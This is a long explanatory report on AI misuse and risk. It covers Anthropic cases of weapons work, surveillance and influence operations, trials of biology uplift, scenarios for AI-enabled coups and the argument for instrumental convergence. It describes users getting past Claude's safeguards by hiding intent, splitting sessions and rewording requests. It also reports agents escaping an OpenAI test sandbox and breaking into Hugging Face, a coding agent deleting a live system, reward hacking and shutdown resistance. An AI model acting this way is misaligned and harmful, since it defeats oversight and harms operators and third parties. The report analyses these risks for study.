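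Similar projects will probably become easier. Anthropic has begun to test how well its models can work out people's locations from scraps of information and engineer a drone to hit a moving target. It reports that the models are improving steadily at both tasks in simulation.

### GTG-87001: a rocket test in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to do the work of a team of software engineers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-87001 and says it had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put any working weapon into service.

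The group used Claude Code mainly for guidance and control, the software that works out where a rocket is and keeps it on course. Its members ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work into sessions that each looked harmless.

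The members then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since they returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

A rocket team can't check its work as quickly or cheaply as a hacker's agent can. A launch shows clearly whether a design works, but it uses up a rocket, takes preparation and may attract attention. Simulation is cheaper, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the rocket. Agents should therefore speed up weapons development less than hacking, at least until simulations become accurate enough to replace most launches. A failed launch is still useful if the team can work out why it failed, which is what the group was asking Claude to help with.

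Anthropic says that the groups in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and knew how to use it. Claude replaced programmers, who may be scarce in a war zone, but it did not supply engines, explosives or a launch site. One group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so it kept some of its gains even after Anthropic closed its accounts.

### GTG-17002: ranking targets in Taiwan

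Software that isn't part of a weapon can also influence which targets an army hits. A China-based user whom Anthropic calls GTG-17002 built a software suite of about 16 modules for jamming and suppressing an enemy's air defences. Over 12 versions, Claude helped with everything from the underlying physics to the user interface.

The suite starts with the positions of an opponent's radars, missile batteries, command posts and communications sites. It calculates the area each radar can cover and how much jamming would shrink it. It then ranks the sites by value and vulnerability, recommends which to suppress first, and assigns jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days.

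Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, air bases and batteries of Patriot and Tien Kung air-defence missiles. Anthropic links the user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army.

Military researchers in many countries model wars that never happen, so a default scenario in a simulation does not mean that an attack has been ordered. The simulation would also need accurate data about Taiwan's defences to produce good results, and Claude could not supply such data if China keeps it secret. Still, someone with apparent military ties used a commercial American model to help plan for a possible war with Taiwan. The user also connected the suite to another model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not monitor it.

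The suite is decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon, because a person would still have to order each strike. The ICRC considers such systems a separate source of risk because they can be unreliable and unpredictable. The difference from an autonomous weapon shrinks if officers approve whatever target the software ranks first. A commander with two minutes for each target may formally make the decision but have no time to question the ranking.

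### Buying parts and writing proposals

Much of the work in a weapons programme is paperwork, and AI can do a lot of it. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for companies in mainland China and Hong Kong that could supply European-made goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude drafted enquiries that hid the intended users, and browser agents collected prices for about 40 items per tender. In briefings, the manager described the purpose as avoiding European trade controls. Anthropic notes that such activity is especially hard to detect because each request for a price or a supplier looks ordinary.

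Another user, whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer, had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. After each draft, the user told Claude to criticise it as a hostile expert would, then used the criticism to improve the next one. An Iran-linked user had Claude help compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces from ship and aircraft signals, satellite images and the captions of public military photographs.

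AI help with sanctions evasion may matter more in the near term than drones that hunt people, though it is less alarming. Sanctions evasion depends on enquiries, translations and invoices, which AI handles well, and the parts obtained can go into weapons that already work.

### Biological weapons and the knowledge barrier

Uplift is most concerning for biological weapons, because a successful attack could kill far more people than a rocket could. Such attacks are very rare. One explanation is that few of the people who want to commit mass murder have the training to do it with a disease. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will remove this barrier. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he warns that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

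AI models know a lot of biology. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Experts who answered parts of it averaged 22 percent, while recent models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Already in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems.

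The usual reply is that knowledge is the easier part. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, illustrates the difficulty with a chain of seven steps that must all succeed. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of completing the chain is

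0.5⁷ = 0.8 percent.

Olvera argues that help with a few steps would leave the overall odds extremely low. If AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50 to 90 percent, the overall chance would be 0.9³ × 0.5⁴, or 4.6 percent. That is still low for any one attacker, but almost six times as high as before, which matters if many people try.

The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts, the chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, and the chance of passing all seven rises to 39 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who doesn't understand a failure will probably repeat it. An adviser who can diagnose mistakes would help most with this problem. Materials, money and the risk of discovery limit the number of attempts, and AI helps less with those.

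People who emphasise hands-on skill often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to make and release biological weapons, but they caused no known deaths. Its chemical weapons did kill people, first in Matsumoto in 1994 and then on the Tokyo underground in 1995, where more than a dozen died. The usual conclusion is that money, degrees and determination can't replace practical experience. But the cult also made mistakes because it lacked knowledge, and some of the material it released was harmless to begin with, which a well-informed adviser might have noticed. Aum's failure with biological weapons therefore supports the sceptics only to the extent that it came from poor laboratory skills rather than bad information.

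### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the best experiment on this question, run in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and could try most tasks as often as they liked, but were trained only in safety and the use of AI.

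Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though its range of uncertainty included no effect.

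Sceptics took the result as confirmation that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks and found another cause. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, which looked like a failure of laboratory skill.

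But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41 percent, about twice the original rate. The models had often given bad advice, so part of the failure happened before the laboratory work began. The 41 percent may overestimate the rate for everyone, because people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory.

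Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, though nobody knows how much. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently expect other obstacles to remain even if AI teaches novices to work in a laboratory.

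### Trials on paper and on the computer

AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, likewise concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

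The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, about half what recent models scored alone. The novices' involvement lowered the scores, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. An agent that works through a problem without waiting for its user's questions could therefore help a novice more than a chatbot does.

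Answering questions is still easier than planning an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, about 140 of them in biology. Some used a pre-release Amazon model, some used only a search engine, and some planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

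The study counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. No biology measure met this standard. Only the radiological plans did, and Amazon then changed the model until it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The strict test makes a false alarm unlikely, but it could miss a smaller benefit that would matter to a determined attacker.

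Anthropic tested people whose expertise was closer to the level at which a small gain might be dangerous. In a trial for the safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would guarantee failure. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than a group with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure.

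Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors in five runs as an agent without a biologist. The sample is small, but it suggests that the biologists added little to what the model could do alone. Even with a perfect document, someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged that none of the plans was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model's help, but leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. One reason for the difference was that the model tended to elaborate on unworkable ideas instead of rejecting them. A beginner may spend months on a bad idea that an expert could spot and drop.

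These results support a narrower worry than Amodei's. The models tested so far seem most useful to people who can already recognise a good plan, and such people are far rarer than angry people with internet access. This may not hold for newer models. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models.

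### Five ambiguous cases

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. The best evidence about human users comes from five cases in Anthropic's September report. All five involved working scientists whose research could support either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

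Two cases concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, Claude's classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application for such work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and regained access to Claude within days of a ban. In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks provided mainly clerical help.

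In the third case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The stated aim was to learn how to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. The last two cases involved state-supported toxin research with largely medical aims. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports.

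Apart from the subject matter, Anthropic was suspicious mainly because the users hid who and where they were. But any scientist in a country without access to Claude has to hide their location to use it, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. The link to a military institute is stronger evidence, though armies also pay for research to protect their troops from disease. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether the institute's research was for a weapon (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

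Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company's cases show that state-supported scientists want American models for sensitive biology and will make some effort to get access to them. Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

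Scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An AI company could read every message from such a researcher and find no malicious intent, because the researcher has none.

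## Surveillance, propaganda and the seizure of power

A government that wants to control a whole population needs a very large staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million inhabitants, as well as a large network of informants. People in such jobs sometimes refuse orders, warn the victims or do the work badly on purpose. If AI agents could do the same work, a ruler would need fewer of them, and perhaps eventually none.

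### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of this argument. It assesses the risk that a small group could use AI to seize a country. The paper reasons that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which gives all these people a little power. A ruler has to win or buy their cooperation, and some will withhold it when an order is plainly illegal. AI systems that did these jobs equally well and obeyed one person would let a coup leader manage without their support. A general strike would achieve little if machines kept the country running, and after the coup the leader could replace even the allies who had helped.

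One of their examples of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973. The American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations alerted the country, and Nixon resigned the following August. An AI agent that silently obeyed such an order would neither obstruct it nor alert the public.

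A plot is much less likely to be exposed if it involves fewer people. Suppose it needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent. If AI agents cut the number of people needed to 20, that chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. A ruler would therefore benefit from AI well before it could replace everyone involved.

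In practice, one person's decision to refuse an order is linked to what others do. Fear and ideology can make a whole unit obey, and one brave officer can encourage others to refuse. Many regimes have found enough willing people to commit mass murder, so human refusal has never been a dependable check.

### Surveillance with a smaller staff

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found and banned state bodies, contractors and a private vendor that were using Claude for surveillance.

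| Operation | What Claude did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, phone interception platform | Most of the software engineering | Directed the design and chose which numbers to look up |
| China, religious affairs intelligence | Turned sources in several languages into dossiers on clergy and believers | Chose the targets and set the report templates |
| China, local police and state security | Wrote daily monitoring reports, profiled activists and sorted ten citizens into categories of police "control" | Set the tasks and reworded a request that Claude had refused |
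| China, probable government contractor | Scored news articles for political sensitivity and drafted official briefings | Set the rules for wording; any enforcement was up to officials |
| China, recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled possible recruits, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated replies | Collected the source messages, made contact and offered payment |
| Iran, two security units | Built tools to identify social media users and analysed 155,216 tweets | Used the tools and ran the case files |
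| Private vendor, apparently Israeli-Singaporean | Sorted social media users by location, social group and political leaning | Supplied the posts; no known use against real targets |

The religious affairs case is the best evidence for the argument about staff. The work had once taken many teams of analysts, but by 2026 one office was producing thousands of investigations a month. Its dossiers covered Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners, and had a section for anything that could give the Chinese state leverage over the person. In the Syrian case, the operator spoke no Arabic and looked for people whose relatives in Xinjiang the Chinese police could threaten.

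In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude build the dossier tool with the warrant check switched off by default, which bypassed a judge who could refuse the request. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

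These systems still depend on people to make arrests. The Iranian case files have a tab marked "action" beside the subject's beliefs and criminal record, but a person has to carry out the action. This limits how many people a state can detain, but the state can frighten many more if they know it reads their messages.

Claude sometimes refused. It rejected a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of their software tools. A request for a browser extension looks less sinister than a request for a list of dissidents, even when the extension helps produce such a list.

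A surveillance system doesn't have to be accurate to be repressive. Suppose Lakana 360 searched for plotters and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of innocent SIM cards. That would be about 250,000 cards. If 2,000 cards belonged to real plotters and the system caught 90 percent of them, the share of correct flags would be

1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 249,980) = 0.7 percent.

Such a list is nearly useless for finding plotters, but that matters little to a government that mainly wants people to be afraid to meet.

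*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different regimes, likewise finds that systems can enable authoritarian practices without being advanced or accurate. The features that enable these practices include merged databases, too much reliance on automation and gaps in oversight, and they do not correspond closely to the type of government. A democracy that merges its tax, health and police records for good reasons makes it easier for a later government to pursue its opponents. Anthropic's surveillance cases include no democratic governments, but this is weak evidence that democracies behave better, since their agencies may use other models.

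### From bot networks to swarms

The operator of a traditional bot network writes a message and has hundreds of accounts post or like it, so that the platform's ranking software treats the subject as popular. Platforms catch these networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly for it to be a coincidence, for example by posting the same text within minutes of each other.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a possible successor. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared objective in varied language, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. For example, one agent might pose as a nurse in a parents' group and chat about children for three months before mentioning a rumour about a vaccine. Another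 might give the same rumour a different slant in a farmers' forum. The agents would compare which version drew more replies and adjust both. Because no two posts would match, the network would be much harder to detect.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others appear to believe, so a thousand invented people could make a fringe view look common. They say the risk depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this effect. In a simulated social network, coordinated sources had no reliable advantage over a single source when both got the same exposure. But the audience was made up of AI agents, which may not respond to a crowd as people do.

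Swarms could do harm without persuading anyone. For example, thousands of personas could abuse a journalist into no longer writing. The operator who sought informants in Syria also planned mass complaints and bot attacks against reporters at the *Uyghur Post*. Propagandists can also try to influence other AI models. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently to get the text into training data.

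Companies already sell some of the necessary tools. Marcus, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, cites the start-up Doublespeed, which advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts", and leaked documents about GoLaxy, an influence system that combines data harvesting with AI personas. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of AI swarms as still emerging.

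### How far nine influence operations spread

Anthropic also disrupted nine influence operations and assessed their reach with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Content in Category One stays within one community on one platform, while content in higher categories has spread to more platforms and a wider public.

| Operation | What Claude did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Category Four |
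| Russian state media, four accounts | Wrote and translated articles, captions and scripts | Ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went on air |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Planned campaigns and wrote content in six languages | Category Three |
| One operator in Bangladesh, for the Awami League party | Invented news stories for automated videos | Category Three |
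| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote human rights reports for a front group and testimony for the UN | Category Three |
| Iranian opposition group in exile | Impersonated an activist and profiled people in Iran | Category Two |
| French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news for about 70 fake sites | Category Two |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysian voters | Built software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Category Two |
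| One operator in Kenya | Wrote pro-government tweets in batches of 50 | Category One |

The operation with the widest rated reach relied on FM radio. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and articles that read like the work of local journalists. Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created and funded in 2017, broadcast the material daily. AI made the station's propaganda cheaper to produce, but the station already had listeners before it used AI.

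The same operator used Claude to manage the staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote the criteria that people in the operation used to score employees' articles. It then recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Forethought concentrates on AI that replaces disloyal people. AI that helps a ruler find and dismiss them weakens the same check, though to a lesser degree, and requires no further technical progress. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants to prompt action by the security forces, but Claude refused.

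The French agency's network shows that publishing in volume can achieve little by itself. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, backed by more than 250 fake commenting accounts, but most of the articles drew little visible engagement. Its sites also published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another, a classic mistake of bot networks.

None of the nine clearly had all the properties of a swarm. The Iranian exile group came closest. Its shared agent kept long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing each session. The group had the agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. But human managers still corrected and approved the group's work.

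Anthropic often catches influence operations before they have time to build an audience, which lowers their measured reach. Anthropic also can't track content closely once it leaves Claude.

### Evidence that AI changes opinions

A propaganda campaign's wide reach does not prove that it changed anyone's mind. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that AI could overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators.

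Laboratory studies find that AI can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after an AI model tried to change their minds. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 percentage points, or 41 percent, more than a single written message did, which implies a shift of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI can be more persuasive than people who are skilled at persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, including whether people signed real petitions.

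Choices between well-known candidates are harder to shift. When more than 2,000 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, their preferences moved by only a couple of points on a 100-point scale, Scientific American reports. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a disguised AI persona's effect could be larger or smaller.

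In one experiment, researchers had AI agents post in a real online debating forum, where people argued with them without knowing they were AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the agents' comments and how they used social identities to gain authority, but it does not measure whether readers changed their views.

Laboratory experiments differ from real campaigns mainly in attention, because participants have agreed to have a conversation, while social media users can scroll past. If a persona moves the people it talks to by 10 points but only one voter in 100 talks to it, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. That could decide a very close election but not most others.

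The monitoring company Cyabra estimated that inauthentic accounts wrote about one in nine posts on six races in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but real users accounted for 99.8 percent of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that three China-linked networks were noticed mostly by their own members. It also puts spending on openly political AI-generated advertisements at more than $187 million, mostly from Republicans, but the Democrats won in a landslide. The result does not prove that the advertisements had no effect, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them.

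A fake video by Storm-1516, a Russian operation, got about 857,000 views in 24 hours, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). A new account posted it and 15 suspected bots shared it at once, but it spread widely only after accounts with large followings picked it up about 12 hours later.

Bots may also influence politicians more than voters. An analysis of 900,000 tweets from Ohio's 2022 elections, described by Donaldson (2026) in *Study*, found that campaigns were more likely than the press or the public to take up issues that bots had promoted. A bot network that few voters notice could therefore change what an election is about, though it is hard to rule out that bots and campaigns were reacting to the same news.

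### Routes to a coup

In April 2025, Forethought described several ways in which future AI could help someone take power by force. It was writing about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

- **Obedience:** A government replaces soldiers with robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, some robots follow the head of state.
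- **Secret loyalty:** The head of an AI company has its models train their successors to serve the company's head covertly. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the army buys weapons built on one of them.
- **Hacking:** Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else seizes or disables the army's autonomous weapons.
- **Secret production:** A company with highly automated factories converts them to make drones before anyone can intervene.

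An attacker might need only a fraction of a country's forces to seize power. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, mostly outside stable democracies. Forethought thinks AI could make coups possible in established democracies too, since a plotter would no longer need to find willing soldiers.

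*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that one of these routes, hacking military AI, now feels more like a near-term threat because Claude Mythos can find and exploit software flaws autonomously at scale. But this route also requires an army that depends on autonomous weapons with shared flaws. Human pilots still flew most small attack drones in Ukraine in 2025, so a hacker who took over every autonomous weapon would not yet control an army.

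### Power stations, rivals and courts

For now, an AI workforce still depends on people. It runs on data centres, electricity and chips, and the technicians who maintain them can refuse to work. Forethought argues that robots will eventually do physical work as well, but a coup leader who acts before then would still need those technicians. Their ability to refuse offers limited protection, however, because a ruler might need a few thousand technicians instead of several hundred thousand soldiers, and could pay and guard them well.

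If several companies sell similar models, a president's opponents can also use them to detect fraud, draft lawsuits and secure their own networks. This is a good reply to scenarios in which one person has exclusive access to the best systems, and Forethought itself considers a single dominant AI project much more dangerous than several competing ones. Access to similar models helps opponents less when the ruler's advantage comes from data or state powers. An opposition party in Mali could use the same model as the intelligence service, but it would not have the whole country's phone records or the power to arrest anyone.

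*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, on the grounds that machines cannot be truly loyal because they have no sense of honour or sacrifice, and that automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The first point is doubtful because a ruler needs obedience more than sincerity. The second overlooks that angry crowds are dangerous to a regime partly because soldiers, unlike obedient machines, may refuse to shoot at them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* gives a stronger reason why relying on AI is risky for a ruler. Anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust it without human forces to keep it in check, which makes it easier for a disloyal system to take over.

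Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies buy from several independent suppliers, and that outside auditors check models for hidden loyalties. It also wants developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups.

If 500 officials each have a small chance of refusing to join a plot, at least one will probably object. Five hundred copies of one AI model, however, are likely to make the same choice, so either nearly all would refuse or nearly all would obey. Good training could therefore make AI a firmer check than people are, but anyone who managed to remove the model's tendency to refuse would remove it from every copy at once. Using models from several suppliers would reduce this danger, provided that the models did not share the same weakness.

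Requiring AI to obey the law would also do little to stop an elected leader who dismantles democracy by mostly legal means. Governments rarely use many of their powers because they lack the staff. With enough agents, a government could examine every tax return, building permit and campaign donation of its opponents while leaving its friends alone. Each prosecution might be lawful, so neither a conscientious official nor a law-abiding model would have an obvious order to refuse. Forethought proposes a separate rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests, but enforcing it would require someone to compare whom the government investigates with whom it leaves alone, and the government holds those records.

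## When an operator loses control of an agent or releases it on purpose

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI agents has less reason to fear a mutiny, but has to trust the agents to do only what the ruler wants. The fourth premise of the argument for concern was that some agents will adopt sub-goals their operators did not want. Hinton gave a version of this premise in 2023, when he warned about robots that decide they need more power. The theory behind his warning is about 15 years older, and an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides a large real case to compare it with. An operator can also give up control on purpose, by releasing an agent that nobody can call back.

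### Why different goals lead to the same sub-goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless it was designed carefully, it would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and it would break into other machines to copy itself onto them.

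The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence. He also objected to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to fill out a tax return, but they do it because the trouble that follows if they don't would get in the way of almost everything else they want. The argument needs only this kind of practical reason, and it runs as follows:

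1. An agent has a final goal and chooses its actions by how much they help to achieve it.
2. Achieving the goal takes time, so what happens to the agent later affects whether it succeeds.
3. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference raise the chance of success for almost any such goal.
4. The agent is capable enough to recognise this and to act on it.
5. Nothing in its goal, its training or its surroundings outweighs these advantages.

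If all of this is true, the agent will try to gain resources, keep running and stop people from interfering, even though nobody asked it to. Resources are the simplest case, since money and computing power are equally useful for medical research and sabotage.

Continued operation matters because an agent that is off can do nothing. Suppose an agent needs ten days for a job, and on each day there is a 5 percent chance that its operator will switch it off. The chance that it gets to finish is

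0.95¹⁰ = 60 percent.

If the agent could prevent the shutdown, the chance would rise to 100 percent, whether the job was to design a vaccine or to wreck a power grid.

Interference includes attempts to change the agent's goal. An agent with a new goal will stop working towards the old one, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist the change. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason is even more basic than survival. A program can copy itself exactly, so it may not matter whether a particular copy keeps running, as long as some copy with the same goal does.

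### Short tasks, modest goals and training

The argument is weaker for short tasks. If the agent in the example needs an hour instead of ten days, the chance of a shutdown is only about 0.2 percent, and resisting would gain it almost nothing. Bostrom applies the point about survival only to goals that extend some way into the future. But developers are training agents for longer and longer tasks, and a war or a surveillance programme has no natural end. Even on a short task, an agent still has a reason to seek resources, just as a student with an hour left in an exam may have a reason to look for the answer key.

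Another objection is that some goals themselves limit an agent's ambitions. The LessWrong wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Operators who set a modest task can also usually, but not always, expect modest methods. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 an Amazon coding agent with a routine bug to fix decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage.

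The most important objection is that developers can train agents not to behave this way, and Omohundro's "unless" allows for this. If developers reliably penalise agents for grabbing access they don't need, the last premise is false. But training rewards what the grader detects, so an agent that cheats unnoticed receives the same reward as one that solved the problem, and learns that cheating works.

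The argument also has a gap, because something can be useful without being worth pursuing. If a weak agent tries to take over its operator's servers, it will probably fail and the operator will shut it down, so it does better by doing its job. This protection shrinks as agents become more capable, because their attempts become more likely to succeed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a flawed program and has to develop a working attack on the flaw. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. To measure the models' full ability, the company had reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking.

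Some agents found a way out of the sandbox. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have material that would help them pass, and they broke into its systems to get it. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution (OpenAI, 2026).

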